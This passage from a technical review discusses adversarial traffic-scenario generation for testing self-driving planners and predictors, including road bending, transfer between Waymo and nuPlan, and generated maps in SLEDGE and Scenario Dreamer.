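| Recorded | 1.13 | 1.16 | 5.49 |
| Baseline diffusion | 1.63 | 2.48 | 4.98 |
| Path Diffuser without candidates | 1.25 | 1.90 | 5.52 |
| Path Diffuser | 1.37 | 1.52 | 5.40 |

On bent roads, the baseline's vehicles drove 0.85 metres farther from the lane centre than on the original roads. For Path Diffuser, the increase was 0.65 metres without the candidates and 0.15 metres with them. The paper does not separate the effect of the candidates as an input from the effect of the guidance. However, the version without candidates came slightly closer to the recorded paths on both original and bent roads.

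The off-road rate would have given the wrong ranking. It counts a vehicle as off the road when it is more than 4 metres from the centreline, and even recorded traffic has a rate of 5.49 per cent. The baseline has the lowest rate because many of its vehicles hardly move.

### What carries over to traffic priors

The results for predictors apply most directly to attacks that use a predictor as their prior, such as CAT. If most of its 32 candidate paths ran straight on at a bend, CAT would have few sensible attacks to choose from. A soft penalty could even do harm, because a prior that favours going straight on would penalize staying on the road more than leaving it.

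The failure rates themselves do not carry over. Scene Attack judges a whole forecast that the predictor makes before reaching the bend, while the models in Safe-Sim and SaFeR choose again every half second. Take the smooth turn above and a car that ignores it at 9.3 m/s. After about 1.5 seconds the car is only 1.6 metres from the lane centre, and the model has had three more chances to correct it. Safe-Sim's route term would also pull the car back towards its lane, whatever the diffusion model had learned. On the other hand, errors can build up in a closed loop, and Lee and colleagues have yet to test Path Diffuser in one. (NeuralNDE gives no guidance here, because Yan and colleagues trained a separate model for each roundabout.)

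The same wrong forecast also has different consequences in a planner and in a traffic model. Suppose a planner predicts that an oncoming car will run straight off the road at a bend, and so leaves no room for it. A tester wants to find this fault. But if the traffic model makes the same error, the simulated car does run off the road, the planner's forecast is correct, and the test misses the fault. A traffic model that cannot handle a layout may therefore hide real failures as well as produce false ones.

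As a simple precaution, a tester could run the traffic on the new layout without an attack and discard the layout if vehicles leave their lanes. This would catch most invented failures. To expose hidden failures, the tester could repeat the run with cars that follow their lanes by rule, since the rule-based predictor handled Scene Attack's bends well.

### Moving a model to another dataset

Testing a traffic model on a second dataset looks like a more natural experiment than bending roads with a formula. Cui and colleagues scored five models of ordinary traffic on both Waymo and nuPlan data, using the 2025 version of the Waymo realism score:

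| Model | Total, Waymo | Total, nuPlan | Map score, Waymo | Map score, nuPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaFeR's model | 0.7730 | 0.6760 | 0.8731 | 0.7257 |
| Diffusion baseline | 0.7644 | 0.6597 | 0.8653 | 0.6939 |
| SMART | 0.7595 | 0.6453 | 0.8652 | 0.6546 |
| GUMP | 0.7446 | 0.5674 | 0.8551 | 0.6173 |
| QCNet | 0.7013 | 0.5840 | 0.8387 | 0.6146 |

Every model did worse on nuPlan, and each model's map score fell more than its motion and interaction scores. With the weights inferred earlier, the map features account for about 57 per cent of the diffusion baseline's drop.

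Too much else differs between the datasets to attribute the drop to unfamiliar roads. The map score depends on where each dataset draws the road edge and how it records traffic lights. The datasets also differ in sensors, choice of scenes and local driving habits. Cui and colleagues trained SaFeR's model on Waymo data but do not state what data the other four models were trained on. They also do not report what a copy of the recordings would score on each dataset, so some of the drop may occur even for perfect traffic.

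Safe-Sim, by contrast, had a better realism distance on nuPlan (0.27) than on nuScenes (0.38), although Chang and colleagues trained its model only on nuScenes. DiffScene's distance was also better on nuPlan (0.42) than on nuScenes (0.52), which suggests that nuPlan traffic is easier to match on this measure.

Unlike the realism distance, the off-road rate takes the map into account. For vehicles other than the attacker and the ego vehicle, it rose from 1.8 per cent on nuScenes to 9.4 per cent on nuPlan. This increase is worrying enough to outweigh the reassuring realism distance, although differences between the maps could again explain part of it. Some of nuPlan's roads are also of a familiar kind, because both datasets include Boston and Singapore.

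*STEP* (2025), a platform for comparing predictors, uses a better control. It tests models trained on Argoverse 2, which comes mostly from the United States, on German recordings from the rounD dataset, and compares them with the same models trained on other rounD recordings. Both versions are tested on the same scenes, so labelling differences affect them equally during testing. But the two training sets differ in country, drivers and roads, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of layout. Researchers could isolate it by holding out whole districts of one city from a single dataset, which would keep the sensors, labels and driving culture the same. Scene Attack isolates layout more strictly, but its roads are artificial.

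### Generating the map as well as the traffic

Generative models of maps can produce a new junction or a missing lane, which Scene Attack's three formulas cannot. In *SLEDGE*, Chitta, Dauner and Geiger (2024) trained a diffusion model on nuPlan to generate the lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians in a square 64 metres across. SLEDGE builds 500-metre routes by repeatedly generating a new square to fit the last. The other cars then follow the same rules as nuPlan's reactive cars.

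Chitta and colleagues tested the planner PDM-Closed. A run counted as a failure if the planner left the road, drove the wrong way, caused a collision or made almost no progress. On easy 100-metre routes with generated traffic, it failed in 7 per cent of runs on real lanes and 22 per cent on generated ones, even though the generated scenes had fewer turns and road users.

The cause of this threefold rise is unclear. The generated lane layouts may be harder than real ones, or they may contain defects. SLEDGE connects two lanes whenever their ends lie within 1.5 metres and their directions differ by less than 60 degrees, which could produce kinks that no real road has. PDM-Closed is rule-based, so a lack of similar training data is unlikely to explain the rise. The other cars probably did not cause it either, because they are constrained to the lane centres.

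*Scenario Dreamer* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2025) replaces the rule-based traffic with a learned model. A diffusion model generates lanes and vehicles directly as sets of points and boxes, and a transformer then drives the vehicles. To make a vehicle adversarial, the method uses *exponential tilting*, which multiplies the probability of each action by an exponential of its score. This makes the same trade-off as guidance in Safe-Sim. These environments were harder than ones based on recordings for planners trained by reinforcement learning, especially when the routes were long or the traffic was adversarial.

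Neither SLEDGE nor Scenario Dreamer searches for maps on which a planner fails. SLEDGE's "hard" routes are those with the most turns, and its "hard" traffic is the most crowded of eight samples. In Scenario Dreamer, a user can set the number of lanes and vehicles, but the attack changes only how the vehicles drive. Scene Attack does search over layouts, but it targets a predictor rather than a planner.

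A search over both could extend the general objective by treating the map M as another variable:

minimise L(x, M) − λ log p(x | s, M) − η log p(M),

where s now covers only the past motion, p(M) is the probability of the map under a generator, and η sets the price of unusual roads. Diffusion models do not readily supply log p(M), so in practice guidance would probably take the place of the last term.

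Bahari and colleagues chose formulas because they argue that learned generators produce artefacts and cannot go beyond the roads they have seen. Results from Chitta and colleagues give some indirect support to the second point. Training on a quarter of their data made little difference to the quality of the generated lanes, possibly because more hours in the same four cities add few new kinds of road, so the smaller sets were about as diverse as the full one.

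The other reason is that the search would favor layouts on which the traffic model drives badly, because a car that leaves its lane and hits the ego vehicle lowers L. The likelihood term would do little to prevent this, since p(x | s, M) is least reliable on those maps. It would be safer to search for difficult maps with rule-based traffic first, and to add a learned attacker only on maps where the same model keeps to its lanes without guidance.
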